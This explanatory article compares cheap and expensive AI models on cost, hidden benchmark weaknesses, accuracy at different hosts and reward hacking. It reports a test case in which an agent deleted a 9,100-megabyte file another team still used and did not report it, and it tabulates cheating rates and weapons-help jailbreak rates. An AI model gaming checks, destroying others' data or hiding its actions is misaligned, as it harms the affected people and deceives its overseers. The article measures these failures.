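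OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of GPT-6 Astra, a flagship only ten weeks older, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Most of the saving comes from Sol's list price, which is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. Cheaper caching may explain the rest. Sol's cached input costs $0.10 per million tokens, based on the 95 per cent discount in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), compared with $1.00 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI sets all these prices, so the 15 per cent figure reflects what buyers pay, and the saving in computing could be quite different.

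### What an equal score can hide

Sol trailed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents. GPT-6.1 Sol was two points behind Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. That decline came mainly from a 14-point drop on a test of questions about code, where the newer model more often left out key facts. A company that upgraded to GPT-6.2 Sol because of its overall score could have ended up with a worse programming assistant.

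The same open-weight model can perform worse at some hosts than at others. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tested 103 hosted versions of six open-weight models on tool use, science questions and recall from long documents. It compared each version with a reference copy that Artificial Analysis ran itself, and 24 scored significantly lower. If every version had been as good as its reference copy, chance alone would have produced only two or three such results at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

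Hosts can cause these losses by storing parameters at lower precision, limiting the length of answers or introducing bugs. Some of these changes save money, but bugs can affect expensive hosts as easily as cheap ones, so the count of 24 doesn't show that low prices cause low accuracy. When a host is cheaper but less accurate, the cost of the extra failures can cancel out its discount.

### Do cheaper models cheat more?

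A model can also appear to finish a task without doing it properly, a problem known as reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often agents do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

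GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra offer the fairest comparison of a cheap and an expensive model, because OpenAI released both on the same day. The first three rows of the table come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the last from Artificial Analysis. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Test | Astra ($40 per million output tokens) | Sol ($10 per million output tokens) |
|---|---|---|
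| Runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Attacks that got help with chemical weapons | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Attacks that got help with biological weapons | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Hallucination rate (guessing when it does not know) | 59% | 55% |

Sol did slightly worse on all three of Gray Swan's tests, but the difference in cheating is about one run in 300, which could easily be chance. Sol guessed less often than Astra when it didn't know an answer. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as its Opus 5.5, yet both cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

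The differences between providers are much larger. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs $7.50 per million output tokens, not much less than Sol, but it cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs. Model generation also seems to matter, since Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, but the closed Grok 4.7 cheated even more often, in 50.9 per cent of runs. Comparing all the cheap models with all the expensive ones would therefore mostly measure differences between providers and model generations.

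Developers who use a cheap model in a cascade still have good reason to test for cheating, because when an agent passes the automatic check by cheating, the request is never sent to the expensive model. In the earlier cascade example, about eight cheats per 100 requests that passed the check would cancel the saving.
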